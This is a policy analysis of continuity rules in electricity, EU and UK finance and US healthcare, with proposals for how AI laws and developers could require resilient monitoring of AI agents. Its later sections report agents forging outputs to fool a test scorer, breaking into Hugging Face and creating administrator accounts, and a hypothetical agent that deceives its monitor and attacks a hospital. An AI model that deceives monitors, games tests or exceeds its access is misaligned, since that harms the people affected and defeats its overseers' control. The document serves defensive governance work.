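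- Once a year, operators measure how long the move takes in a simulated loss and run the backup for at least two hours without a break.
- They review the plan every year and update it within 60 days of any change to its contents.

A reliability coordinator needs a backup control centre, either its own or another organization's. Balancing authorities and transmission operators may use a contractor's service instead, if certified operators staff it. Their backup must cover monitoring, control, logging and alarms well enough to meet every standard that applies to the main site.

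NERC and its regional bodies check compliance and repeatedly ask for dated evidence, such as old versions of the plan and records of each test. FERC, the US energy regulator that approved the standard, says it can oversee NERC's enforcement or enforce the standard itself.

Like the NIST guide, the standard is better suited to a fire than to a compromise. It deals with a control centre that becomes "inoperable", a word that doesn't clearly describe a centre whose screens work but show false readings.

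The independence rule bars the two sites from depending on each other, but its wording allows both to depend on the same outside supplier. If both run the same security software, one faulty update could disable them together. The duty to keep the backup consistent with the main site creates a similar problem. Operators can't use a backup with outdated settings, but automatic copying would also copy an intruder's changes.

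The requirement for a backup does not apply while either site is down unexpectedly or for planned work of up to two weeks, so operators don't need a third site. An operator that expects to be without one of its sites for more than six months has six months to submit a plan for restoring it. An intruder who waited for planned work on the backup would need to disable only one control centre.

The yearly test is useful mainly for finding faults. As with shutdown drills, even 20 successes in a row would be weak evidence of reliability, and yearly testing would take 20 years to produce them.

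### The EU's rules for financial companies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, applies to most of the EU's about 22,000 financial companies, including banks, insurers and stock exchanges, with lighter duties for the smallest. A company must keep an inventory of its systems, recording what each one does and what it depends on, and update it at least once a year.

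Most companies set their own recovery time and recovery point objectives, taking into account how critical each function is and how its loss would affect the market. For a few kinds of company on which all the others rely, the European Union fixed the limits in technical standards that supplement the act:

| Company | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central counterparty (clearing house) | Stands between buyer and seller and completes the trade if one of them fails | Critical functions back within 2 hours |
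| Central securities depository | Keeps the record of who owns which securities | Recovery time objective of at most 2 hours |
| Trading venue | Matches buyers with sellers | Trading back within or close to 2 hours, with almost no data lost |

Clearing houses also have to finish their end-of-day payments on time "in all circumstances". They and the depositories need a second processing site, far enough away or different enough that the same event is unlikely to hit both.

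The monitoring rules are closer to an AI developer's concerns. Financial companies must have automatic alerts for anything that damages the completeness or integrity of their logs, so a gap in the records should raise an alarm. They must also protect records of suspicious activity against tampering, in storage and in transit, and prioritize alerts so that staff can deal with them outside working hours too. Unlike the electricity standard, the financial rules list signs that an intruder may have compromised a system as a criterion for starting the response, even if nothing has stopped working.

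A company also has to design its network so that staff can disconnect or divide it instantly. Its response plans have to cover scenarios such as attacks by insiders, the loss of key staff and the failure of a supplier. The company has to test the plans at least once a year, using scenarios that include an attack and a switch to the backup systems. The test has to show that critical functions can run on the backup for long enough and then return to normal. Internal auditors who are independent of the response team review the plans.

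When a company restores a backup on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the "source" system. Otherwise, as at Maersk, malware on a connected system could destroy the restored data. In February 2024 someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, whether "source" means the working system that the data came from or the system that stores the backup. EIOPA answered in *DORA038* that the term has no definition. If it means only the backup store, a bank could restore clean data straight onto an infected working system, so a cautious bank would keep the restoration system separate from both. After restoring the data, the company must also check it, for instance by comparing its records with those of other companies.

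Each company needs a crisis plan for telling clients, business partners and, where appropriate, the public about major incidents. The plan has to distinguish between staff handling the incident and staff who only need to know about it, and at least one person must be responsible for dealing with the media. The company must also send its supervisor a first notice, an update and a final report on each major incident, using standard forms. If a technical failure prevents it from submitting a form, it has to notify the supervisor some other way. The EU evidently expected that an attack might disable the reporting channel.

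Suppliers are the hardest part, because a bank can't inspect a large cloud company as easily as its own server room. Under the act, a bank stays fully responsible for its duties even when a supplier does the work. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, test its plans for leaving an important supplier, and be able to end a contract if the supplier's security proves weak. The act also puts critical technology suppliers, including cloud companies, under direct EU oversight. This makes sense when hundreds of banks use the same few suppliers, since no single bank can see how many others would fail at the same time.

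### Threat-led penetration tests

The EU's most demanding test for financial companies is the threat-led penetration test, in which hired hackers study the methods of real criminals and spies, then use them against a company's live systems. Supervisors choose which companies must take it, based on their importance to the financial system and their technology risks.

The company proposes which critical functions the test should cover, and the supervisor has to approve the scope. After the attack, the company agrees on a plan to fix the weaknesses the hackers found, and sends the supervisor a summary of the findings, the plan, and proof that the test followed the rules. It repeats the test at least every three years, or more often if the supervisor asks.

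Companies may use their own staff to carry out the test attacks if the supervisor agrees, but every third test needs outside attackers, and the largest banks must always use them. An outside firm must supply the information about likely threats. Banks that share a supplier can test it together, so the supplier doesn't face the same attack dozens of times.

A test on live systems is much better evidence than a plan, because the testers aren't limited by the plan's assumptions. They may find a forgotten account or a connection that the inventory left out. But three years is a long time between tests. If a company tests exactly every three years, its last test is on average 18 months old, and the company may have replaced the system since.

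The supervisor's certificate confirms only that the company carried out the test properly, so customers can't treat it as a sign of strong security. A company whose defences failed in the first hour would still get one. This is a good arrangement, because companies would choose weak attackers if they could lose the certificate by failing to stop them.

### Impact tolerances in the United Kingdom

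British financial regulators base their continuity rules on the harm an outage does to people outside the company. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets, introduced nearly identical rules in March 2022. Companies had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could meet them.

An important business service is a service a company provides to outsiders whose failure could threaten the company, its customers or the financial system. For each service, the company sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can allow before that harm begins. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of payments delayed. The company must be able to stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

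An impact tolerance applies to a whole service as a customer experiences it, and the company works out the recovery times of its systems from there. A recovery time objective instead applies to a function or a system, and a company usually picks it by weighing costs against its own losses. The FCA's *Building operational resilience*, the 2021 policy statement that introduced the regulator's rules, draws this contrast and describes ordinary business continuity planning as done "with an eye to the firm's own commercial interests".

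When companies set a tolerance, they must assume that an outage has already happened, however likely it is and whatever might cause it. This prevents a common evasion, in which managers accept a slow recovery because they think they will never need one. The PRA does accept, however, that some banks will exceed their tolerances if power or telephone lines fail across the country.

### One payment service, step by step

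Take a hypothetical bank whose customers send money through an app. All the figures are invented.

The bank first lists its important services. *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the current chapter of the FCA's rulebook, tells companies to treat each service separately, so the bank can't just write "retail banking". The list would include sending a payment, since many customers rely on it and need it quickly, but not the payroll department, because it serves the bank itself.

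The fraud check is an internal function, so it can't be an important service in its own right. But if no payment can leave the bank until the check clears it, the check is part of the payment service and has to be just as resilient. In a similar example from the PRA, a trade needs clearance from the risk department, so the clearance process must be resilient, but the rest of the department need not be. If the bank let payments through without the fraud check, this requirement would not apply to the check. This limits how far the UK method protects monitors, because one that only observes can fail without stopping the service.

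The bank then sets its tolerance for disruption. It judges that customers start to miss house purchases and bills after four hours without payments, and that its own survival would be at risk only after two days. Because the FCA is concerned with customers and the PRA mainly with the bank, the bank sets a tolerance of four hours for the FCA and 48 hours for the PRA, and works towards the stricter one. It adds a second limit of 120,000 delayed payments because the tolerance has to suit peak demand. On an ordinary day the bank handles 20,000 payments an hour, so it reaches the four-hour limit first, with 80,000 payments delayed. On payday it handles 60,000 an hour and reaches the 120,000 limit in two hours.

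The bank then maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that the service needs, including those of its suppliers. It finds that the app and the telephone service for emergencies use the same login system, so customers would lose both if that system failed.

It tests two scenarios on payday. In the first, the login system fails and staff switch to a reserve in 90 minutes. The outage delays 90,000 payments but stays within both limits.

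In the second, an intruder changes payees' account numbers, so the app keeps running but sends money to the wrong people. The PRA's guidance states that a service that keeps running without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance. Staff stop the payments, then take three hours to restore the account numbers and another two and a half to check them. The total of five and a half hours is too long even on an ordinary day.

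The bank has to fix this and test again. It starts keeping an hourly copy of the account numbers on a separate system, which cuts the checking to half an hour and the whole recovery to three and a half hours. That is enough for an ordinary day, but on payday it would still delay 210,000 payments. So the bank also prepares a degraded mode. One hour into the outage, it allows payments to payees on a verified list, who receive 70% of all payments. The outage then delays 60,000 payments in the first hour and 18,000 an hour for the remaining two and a half hours. The total is 105,000, and the bank is now within both limits.

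Finally, the bank writes a self-assessment of its services, tolerances, maps, tests and remaining weaknesses. The board has to approve it, and the bank keeps every version for at least six years in case the FCA asks to see it.

If a real attack follows and staff still can't verify the account numbers after four hours, the tolerance doesn't require the bank to restart payments. Both regulators accept that resuming a service can do more harm than leaving it off, and the FCA tells companies that they should generally not resume if doing so would put customers at greater risk. Restarting to meet a rigid deadline could send more money to the wrong people, so the bank should keep payments stopped and notify the regulator that it has exceeded its tolerance.

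The weak point is that the bank chose the four-hour limit itself, and a less scrupulous bank could choose eight hours and pass every test. In the PRA's example of a company that holds securities for investors, customers suffer after six hours and the company itself is in danger after eight, but those figures aren't a norm for other firms. Boards have to justify their tolerances and supervisors can challenge them, so the method depends on supervisors who know enough to recognize a tolerance that is too long.

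### Contingency plans in American healthcare

American hospitals, clinics and health insurers have to protect patients' electronic records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its security rule requires a contingency plan with several parts. Petronella Tech's *HIPAA Contingency Plan 45 CFR 164.308(a)(7)*, a security company's guide, quotes the regulation on each:

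- The data backup plan provides for "retrievable exact copies" of the records.
- The disaster recovery plan provides for restoring lost data.
- The emergency-mode operation plan keeps critical processes going that protect the security of the records while the organization works in an emergency.
- Staff periodically test and revise these plans.
- They assess which applications and data matter most.

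The backup, disaster recovery and emergency-mode plans are mandatory. Testing and the assessment of critical systems are "addressable", which means an organization must consider them but can document why one isn't reasonable in its circumstances and do something equivalent instead.

The US health department explained in a newsletter that the emergency-mode plan covers critical functions that protect the security of health data, rather than patients' treatment (HHS, 2018). A hospital that switches to paper during an attack, for example, still has to keep unauthorized people from reading the charts. The other regimes mainly protect a service, whereas this plan is meant to keep a safeguard working while the service around it is disrupted.

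The rule is vague about almost everything else, so organizations have to fill in the details themselves. It sets no time limit and doesn't require backups to be separate from the systems they protect. A hospital could keep its "exact copies" on the same network as the originals, where ransomware could encrypt both. Exact copies also don't help if the records were falsified before they were copied. UConn's *Business Continuity Disaster Recovery* (2024), the policy of a university with health departments, largely restates the federal list and tells each department to write its own plan.

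The HIPAA rule is flexible because it applies to village doctors as well as hospital chains, and a two-hour limit would be unreasonable for a village doctor. The UK regulators solved the same problem by making each company set a limit that suits it, and HIPAA could have required that too.

### The four regimes side by side

| | EU finance (DORA) | UK finance | North American electricity (EOP-008-2) | US healthcare (HIPAA) |
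|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must continue | Critical or important functions | Important services to outsiders | Monitoring and control of the grid | Access to health records and protection of them |
| Time limit | Set by the company; about 2 hours for market infrastructure | Set by the company as an impact tolerance | 2 hours | None |
| Independence from the failed system | Separate systems for restoring backups | No fixed rule; mapping should reveal shared systems | Main site and backup may not depend on each other | None |
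| Covers false data as well as outages | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| Test | Yearly; live attack every 3 years for selected companies | Regular scenarios, which may be on paper | Yearly, with 2 hours on the backup | Periodic, but conditional |
| Who checks | Internal auditors and financial supervisors | The board, the PRA and the FCA | NERC, its regional bodies and FERC | The US health department |

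The electricity standard is the strictest on time and independence, but it covers only one function. Its two-hour limit is feasible because every control centre does roughly the same job. The financial rules deal much better with an intruder who corrupts the data but leaves the systems running. No regime in the table combines a fixed time limit for every company, full independence from the failed system and a test with false data.

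### Evidence from the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world by releasing a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. This was a common-cause failure, in which the shared dependency was the tool companies had installed to protect themselves.

The outage tested the UK rules eight months before the final deadline. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes insights on operational resilience after CrowdStrike outage* (2024), a law firm's summary of the regulator's findings, reports that the effect on companies varied, that no part of the financial sector was hit harder than the others, and that consumers suffered minimal harm. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* gives examples of companies that responded effectively because they had followed the regulator's rules. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports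 that these companies were better prepared to decide which services to restore first and communicated well with customers.

A bank that has already listed its important services and mapped their systems can plausibly recover faster, because it knows which of 10,000 crashed computers to repair first. An unprepared organization has to work that out during the outage, as Ireland's health service did in 2021.

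But this is weak evidence that the rules caused the good result. The FCA was judging its own policy, and companies that had done the work early may have recovered faster simply because they were better managed. We also can't conclude much from "minimal harm" without knowing how much harm there would have been under the old rules. A better study would compare recovery times at companies just above and just below the size threshold for the FCA's rules, since these companies should be similar in most other ways.

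The outage also tested only part of what matters in a compromise. Everyone could see that the computers had crashed, the cause soon became public, and the data on the machines was intact. Companies didn't have to work out whether someone had falsified their records or was listening to their calls. A bank that did well in July 2024 showed that it can restore services in a sensible order, but not that it can recognize altered account numbers.

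Reuters' *UK finance firms told to beef up buffers against CrowdStrike-like events* (2024) reports that problems at unregulated suppliers were the leading cause of the operational incidents that companies reported to the FCA between 2022 and 2023. Rules that cover only the banks' own computers would miss these problems. This supports the EU's decision to oversee critical suppliers directly, though it doesn't show that the oversight works.

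There is even less public evidence on threat-led tests. Companies send their findings to supervisors in confidence, because a list of a bank's weaknesses would help criminals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a bank does better in its second test than in its first, which would be the best evidence of whether the tests improve security. The EU's supervisory authorities must publish yearly figures on the number, nature, effects and costs of major incidents. After several years these figures could show a trend, but attacks are also changing, so even a steady number of incidents would be hard to interpret.

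In 2021 the FCA wrote that it couldn't quantify with certainty when its policy would pay for itself, though it expected the rules to become worthwhile in the short to medium term. It compared the industry's costs over five years with the cost of past disruptions to see how many incidents the rules would need to prevent. If the rules cost £600 million and a typical outage costs £30 million (both figures are invented), the rules break even after preventing 20 outages. This method shows what the policy has to achieve, but nobody can count outages that didn't happen.

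### Do the rules reward paperwork?

Critics object, with some reason, that companies can satisfy such rules with documents. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) surveyed hospitals on their plans for losing electronic health records. Almost all reported having a written plan, but only about two-thirds said it covered all four HIPAA requirements in the survey (backup, disaster recovery, emergency mode, and testing and revision). The answers were self-reported, so the true share may have been lower. The inspectors visited only six hospitals to look more closely.

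The complaint is common in Britain too. Drova's *SYSC15A and the credibility gap* summarizes the FCA's observations of companies as the deadline arrived. Many maps included a company's direct suppliers but not the suppliers' suppliers. Scenario tests were limited, and boards rarely challenged the tolerances that managers proposed. Drova concludes that many companies can describe their resilience but far fewer can prove it. Drova is a vendor that benefits if companies believe this, and its account of the FCA's views is second-hand. Still, these weaknesses are the ones to expect when companies show their resilience mainly through a written self-assessment. The UK rules also allow tests on paper, so a team can record a pass after agreeing in a meeting that it would restore the payment service in three hours.

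Even under the electricity standard, violation grades depend partly on paperwork. NERC grades violations from "lower" to "severe". A plan that lacks one of its six required parts counts as a lower violation, whether the missing part is a description of the backup's location or the two-hour limit. For the yearly test, NERC penalizes an operator that doesn't measure how long the move takes, but the grades don't cover an operator that measures it and finds that it took three hours. An auditor could still argue that such an operator has broken the two-hour rule.

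The grades for the test are more sensible in other respects, because skipping the test is graded as worse than failing to document it. An operator that runs the test but doesn't document it commits a "lower" violation, while one that doesn't run it, or stops within half an hour, commits a "severe" one.

British supervisors have answered the criticism in several ways. The FCA's *Operational resilience* page gives examples of good and poor practice so that companies can see what falls short. The PRA expects tests to become more sophisticated over time and to include scenarios that a company expects to fail. Directors then have to explain to supervisors why they accept the failure. This is a clever requirement because a company that reports only successes has either chosen easy scenarios or hidden the hard ones. The FCA can also order a company to take specific steps if it finds the company's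 self-assessment inadequate.

The legal duty is stricter than the critics suggest. A British company must be able to stay within its tolerance, so one that exceeds it in a plausible scenario has broken the rule, however good its documents are. But supervisors usually discover a breach after an outage. Until then they have to rely on tests, and they can't demand complete realism because the PRA doesn't want a test to create a material risk of the disruption it simulates. For example, a bank would learn a great deal by switching off its real payment system at noon on payday, but doing so might make it exceed its tolerance.

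Documents are also useful, since staff need lists and printed plans during an outage. The criticism is strongest against HIPAA, which lets an organization skip testing if it can justify doing so and sets no deadline. It is weakest against rules that require a measured result, such as those under which grid operators time the move to their backup or testers attack a bank's live systems.

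## What AI laws and company policies require, and what they could borrow

The AI laws discussed here require developers to protect their models and report serious incidents, but they set no deadline for restoring monitoring after it goes down. Grid operators and clearing houses, by contrast, must recover from the loss of their main systems within two hours.

### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Recital 115, an explanatory passage of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the cybersecurity duty to the model's physical infrastructure and lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats to consider.

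The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

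In the United States, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its final version uses California's definition of a reportable incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

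| Duty | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the models | Adequate cybersecurity for models and their physical infrastructure | Large developers publish and follow practices for protecting unreleased weights |
| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Undergo outside checks | Independent evaluators, or a justification for doing without them | Large developers describe how they use third parties; no compulsory audit |
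| Keep monitoring running | Monitoring after release, but no limit on outages | No limit on outages |

The Code comes closest to a continuity duty in its rules on reports to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. A developer must explain in its report why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. If the explanation relies on a monitor, a long outage of that monitor should count as grounds for an update, but the update is due only within "a reasonable amount of time". The Code also requires developers to give the people who manage these risks enough staff, money and computing power. A safety team could use this requirement to argue for reserve machines.

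In California, any continuity duty depends on what the developer has promised. If a large developer writes in its framework that it will stop its agents within 15 minutes of losing its monitor, it has to keep that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that fines can reach $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as one. A company that leaves the promise out of its framework can't be fined for breaking it, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

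### Which compromises a developer must report

Under California's SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The other categories all require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that its developer no longer controls. If criminals encrypted the servers that run a developer's monitors and nobody was hurt, the law would not require a report, even if the developer let its agents run unmonitored for days.

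The Code has a similar gap. Its reporting deadlines apply when the developer's own model contributed to the harm, directly or indirectly. They don't cover a human attack on the monitoring system unless the model played some part.

The July attack on Hugging Face would be easier to classify under the Code than under SB 53. It was a serious cybersecurity breach involving OpenAI's models, which the Code requires developers to report within five days. Under SB 53, with no known injuries, it would probably count only as deception. Agents did forge command outputs, but they did so to mislead an automatic scorer. Lawyers could dispute whether this undermined OpenAI's monitoring, and whether ExploitGym, which tests hacking, was "designed to elicit" deception.

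Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September caused no serious harm, so the definition would probably exclude that incident. The Code partly fills this gap by listing near misses among the events that may justify updating a model's report. Near misses are especially useful for continuity planning because they can reveal a broken monitor before anyone is hurt.

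### Reporting deadlines for an imagined compromise

Suppose a hospital in Europe calls a developer in California at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. An AI agent doing an ordinary coding job has deceived the developer's monitor, broken into the hospital's network and switched off equipment. One patient is injured and others are in danger. The agent has also taken over the developer's login system, so staff have no email and can't read their logs. The staff immediately recognize their own model from details the hospital reads out.

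The developer has signed the Code and operates in New York. Counting calendar days, it faces these deadlines:

| Deadline | Where | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 (24 hours) | California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 3 March (2 days) | EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 4 March, 09:00 (72 hours) | New York | A critical safety incident |
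| 6 March (5 days) | EU | A serious cybersecurity breach |
| 11 March (10 days) | EU | A death |
| 16 March (15 days) | California and EU | Any critical safety incident (California); serious harm to health (EU) |
| 31 March | EU | Four weeks since an initial report on 3 March |
| 14 June | EU | 60 days since the incident ended, if that was on 15 April |

The first notice goes to the police or another authority that can deal with the danger. California's 15-day report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the European reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities.

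On Wednesday 3 March, staff may not know whether the disruption at the hospital is irreversible. They should assume it is, because the two-day limit also applies if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model caused such a disruption. The Code allows exceptions to its deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", but a developer would be unwise to assume that losing its email qualifies.

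Most of these periods start when the developer learns of its model's involvement (EU) or of the incident itself (California). A developer with broken monitoring learns later, so it gets a later deadline. In the example, the hospital called the developer, which otherwise might not have known for weeks. Regulators could close this loophole by asking developers to state in every report when they could first have known if their monitoring had worked.

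Calls from outsiders are a common way to discover incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Under the Code, developers should make such reporting easy. If the only contact is an email address on the company's own servers, it stops working when those servers are compromised, but a telephone number with an outside provider would still work.

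### Reporting from offline records

The developer can fill in most of an initial report without its own systems, provided staff have kept the offline records described earlier.

| Information required | Offline record |
|---|---|
| When the incident began and ended (EU); its date (California) | Paper log of calls and events |
| The harm and who suffered it (EU) | Notes of the call with the hospital |
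| Chain of events (EU); a short description (California) | Handover notes, with guesses marked as guesses |
| Which model was involved (EU); whether the incident concerned internal use (California) | Nightly copy of the list of running models |
| Material showing the model's involvement (EU) | The hospital's logs and separately stored network records |
| The developer's response and advice to authorities (EU) | Notes of the stop officer and incident lead |
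| Why the incident qualifies (California) | Printed copy of the legal definition |

The Code lets a developer estimate dates and say that some information isn't available yet, and California lets developers amend a report later. It is therefore better to file a short report on time than to file a complete one late. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease managers' worries about putting one on paper. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

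Paper records are not enough for the later reports. The EU's final report must analyze the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and cover related patterns such as earlier near misses. Only logs contain this information, and they must be stored where the intruder can't reach them. The Commission considers it essential to collect such information before an incident because, as act legal reports, it is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer notices one.

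The Code also requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years. This rule doesn't mention separate storage, but a developer would still break it if an intruder deleted the only copy, so the rule indirectly gives developers a reason to keep backups.

Staff also need a way to submit the report. Unlike the EU's rules for banks, the Code's reporting measures include no fallback for a developer that can't send its report in the usual way. A developer can ask each authority now for a telephone number and postal address, and print these along with blank forms. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the Commission has drafted a standard template for high-risk AI systems, which have separate reporting rules.

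### What companies disclose

Companies publish little about how they would keep operating after their systems were compromised. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what developers disclosed about serious incidents. It found no published framework for reporting them at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

OpenAI said in the institute's survey that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff from several departments, including protocols for AI safety incidents. It could also return a released model to an earlier version worldwide, and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Eight months after the survey findings, OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. A plan for withdrawing a flawed product evidently did not prepare staff for an agent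 inside the company's own network.

The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most specific answers. It said it had a documented emergency plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, had held at least one live drill in the previous 12 months, and could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. These answers are self-reported. They closely follow a checklist, so other companies may do the same things without having said so.

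The next table combines both assessments with what the four large developers have published themselves. "Nothing found" means only that a company has not disclosed a practice in these sources.

| Company | Incident response plan | Exercises | Backups | Named roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised in its 2024 policy | Promised in its 2024 policy | Resumed training from an earlier checkpoint in 2026 | Senior executive responsible for the policy |
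| OpenAI | Formal plans, according to its survey answer | Attacks on its own research environments in September 2026 | Can restore earlier versions of released models | Response leads and on-call staff |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Meta | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised procedures for pausing training and for handling security incidents involving model weights, as well as exercises to practise them. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, the version the institute read,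 says the company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. This aim concerns what a model can do, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a broken monitor.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the group's best practices would score 54%. The gap between this combined score and the median was biggest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Anthropic got 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while most companies got zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

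These scores measure written commitments, and the SaferAI team warns that companies may do more or less in practice. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's new escalation rules, so some scores are probably out of date. The criticism of loose wording still applies. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final say. On 20 September, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether to stop a run even though the company had written rules.

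METR's (2025) outline of a safety framework, based on the Code, includes a heading on readiness for serious incidents. Developers could fill these gaps there by stating how long they will let agents run without a monitor, who may stop the agents, and when they last held a drill.

### Plans shared with governments and other developers

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes that governments, AI companies and outside experts write disaster resilience plans together. Each plan would set out who may take which actions to contain an incident. A government agency would hold the plan, investigate the causes of incidents and request remedies. This would help a developer under attack, because someone outside the company would have a copy and know whom to call.

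The proposal, from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, would activate the plan whenever an incident invalidates or weakens the developer's safety case. This trigger is so sensitive that 19 trivial questions to a chatbot would have activated the plan, because OpenAI's safety case in September assumed that its model couldn't reach the live internet. That incident would have justified an early warning to the agency but not a full emergency response. If such incidents were frequent, officials would soon pay less attention.

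An incident response plan needs levels of severity, which the industry hasn't agreed on. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers establish escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

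Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three severity classes and two kinds of response. Automatic circuit-breakers would interrupt a system that goes out of control by accident, much as a stock exchange halts trading. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, people would escalate step by step, from isolating it to shutting down networks or even power. The framework concerns catastrophes, but its lowest severity class includes measures a single developer could take, such as automatic shutdown and closer monitoring.

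In the first hour, a responder may not be able to tell an accident from deliberate resistance. The July agents were cheating on a test, and METR needed six days at OpenAI to establish much of their motive. A developer should begin with the automatic stop because it is useful in both cases. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, but a developer needs trustworthy monitoring to choose between the responses and to know when the danger is over.

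Developers would also benefit from shared playbooks, because one agent can cause incidents at several organizations. Gekker and colleagues recommend separate instructions for each role. The company that runs the model might isolate its servers, freeze training and return to a safe checkpoint, while a customer disconnects the affected application. Joint exercises would show whether the instructions are compatible and who has the authority to take disruptive steps. With a shared playbook, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have known in July whom to phone at the other company and which credentials to compare first.

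The paper suggests spreading such lessons through an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those that banks and energy companies already have. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute found the details of how the agreement is used unclear. A centre would need legal protection for companies that report in good faith. It would also need strong security, because it would hold a list of every member's recent weaknesses, which would be very useful to an intruder.

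### A requirement for agent monitoring

The table shows how a regulator could turn the borrowed rules into a requirement for one service. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Detect and stop unauthorized actions by AI agents that can use tools, including agents used only inside the company | UK finance |
| Impact tolerance | No more than 15 minutes or 2,000 agent-hours without trustworthy monitoring, whichever comes first | UK finance |
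| Independent fallback | A reserve monitor that shares no login, machines, log source, AI model or supplier with the main one; otherwise the agents stop | Electricity grid |
| Test | A timed loss of monitoring every month, two hours on the reserve every year, falsified logs every year, outside attackers every three years | Electricity grid and EU finance |
| Supervisor | An authority that receives the measured times, can watch a test and can order improvements | UK and EU finance |

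The definition of the service has to include internal use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were never offered for sale. It also has to name monitoring as a separate service. The British rules would not do this for a monitor that only observes.

The 15-minute limit is short because harm can begin quickly. In June, agents created two administrator accounts within 25 minutes of their first break-in. The second limit, 2,000 agent-hours, accounts for how many agents are running. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour, so 8,000 agents would reach this limit in 15 minutes and 20,000 would reach it in six. A small company with 50 agents would use only 12.5 agent-hours before the time limit applied.

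Suppose a developer with 20,000 agents plants a harmless violation every three minutes and allows one minute for the resulting page. Each agent's permission to run lasts two minutes, and a separate system renews it only while the tests succeed. In the monthly test, the organizer cuts off the monitor just after a successful check at 14:00:

- 14:03: the next planted violation produces no page.
- 14:04: a timer on the separate system raises the alarm and stops renewing permissions.
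- 14:06: the last permission expires and the last agent stops.

If the permissions expire evenly over the final two minutes, the agents have run for five minutes on average, or about 1,670 agent-hours in total, so the developer passes. But if one check in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason, the system will stop all the agents about once every two days. Waiting for two failed checks would prevent most of these false stops, but the alarm would come after seven minutes, which is too late. The developer has to make its checks more reliable, run them more often or run fewer agents.

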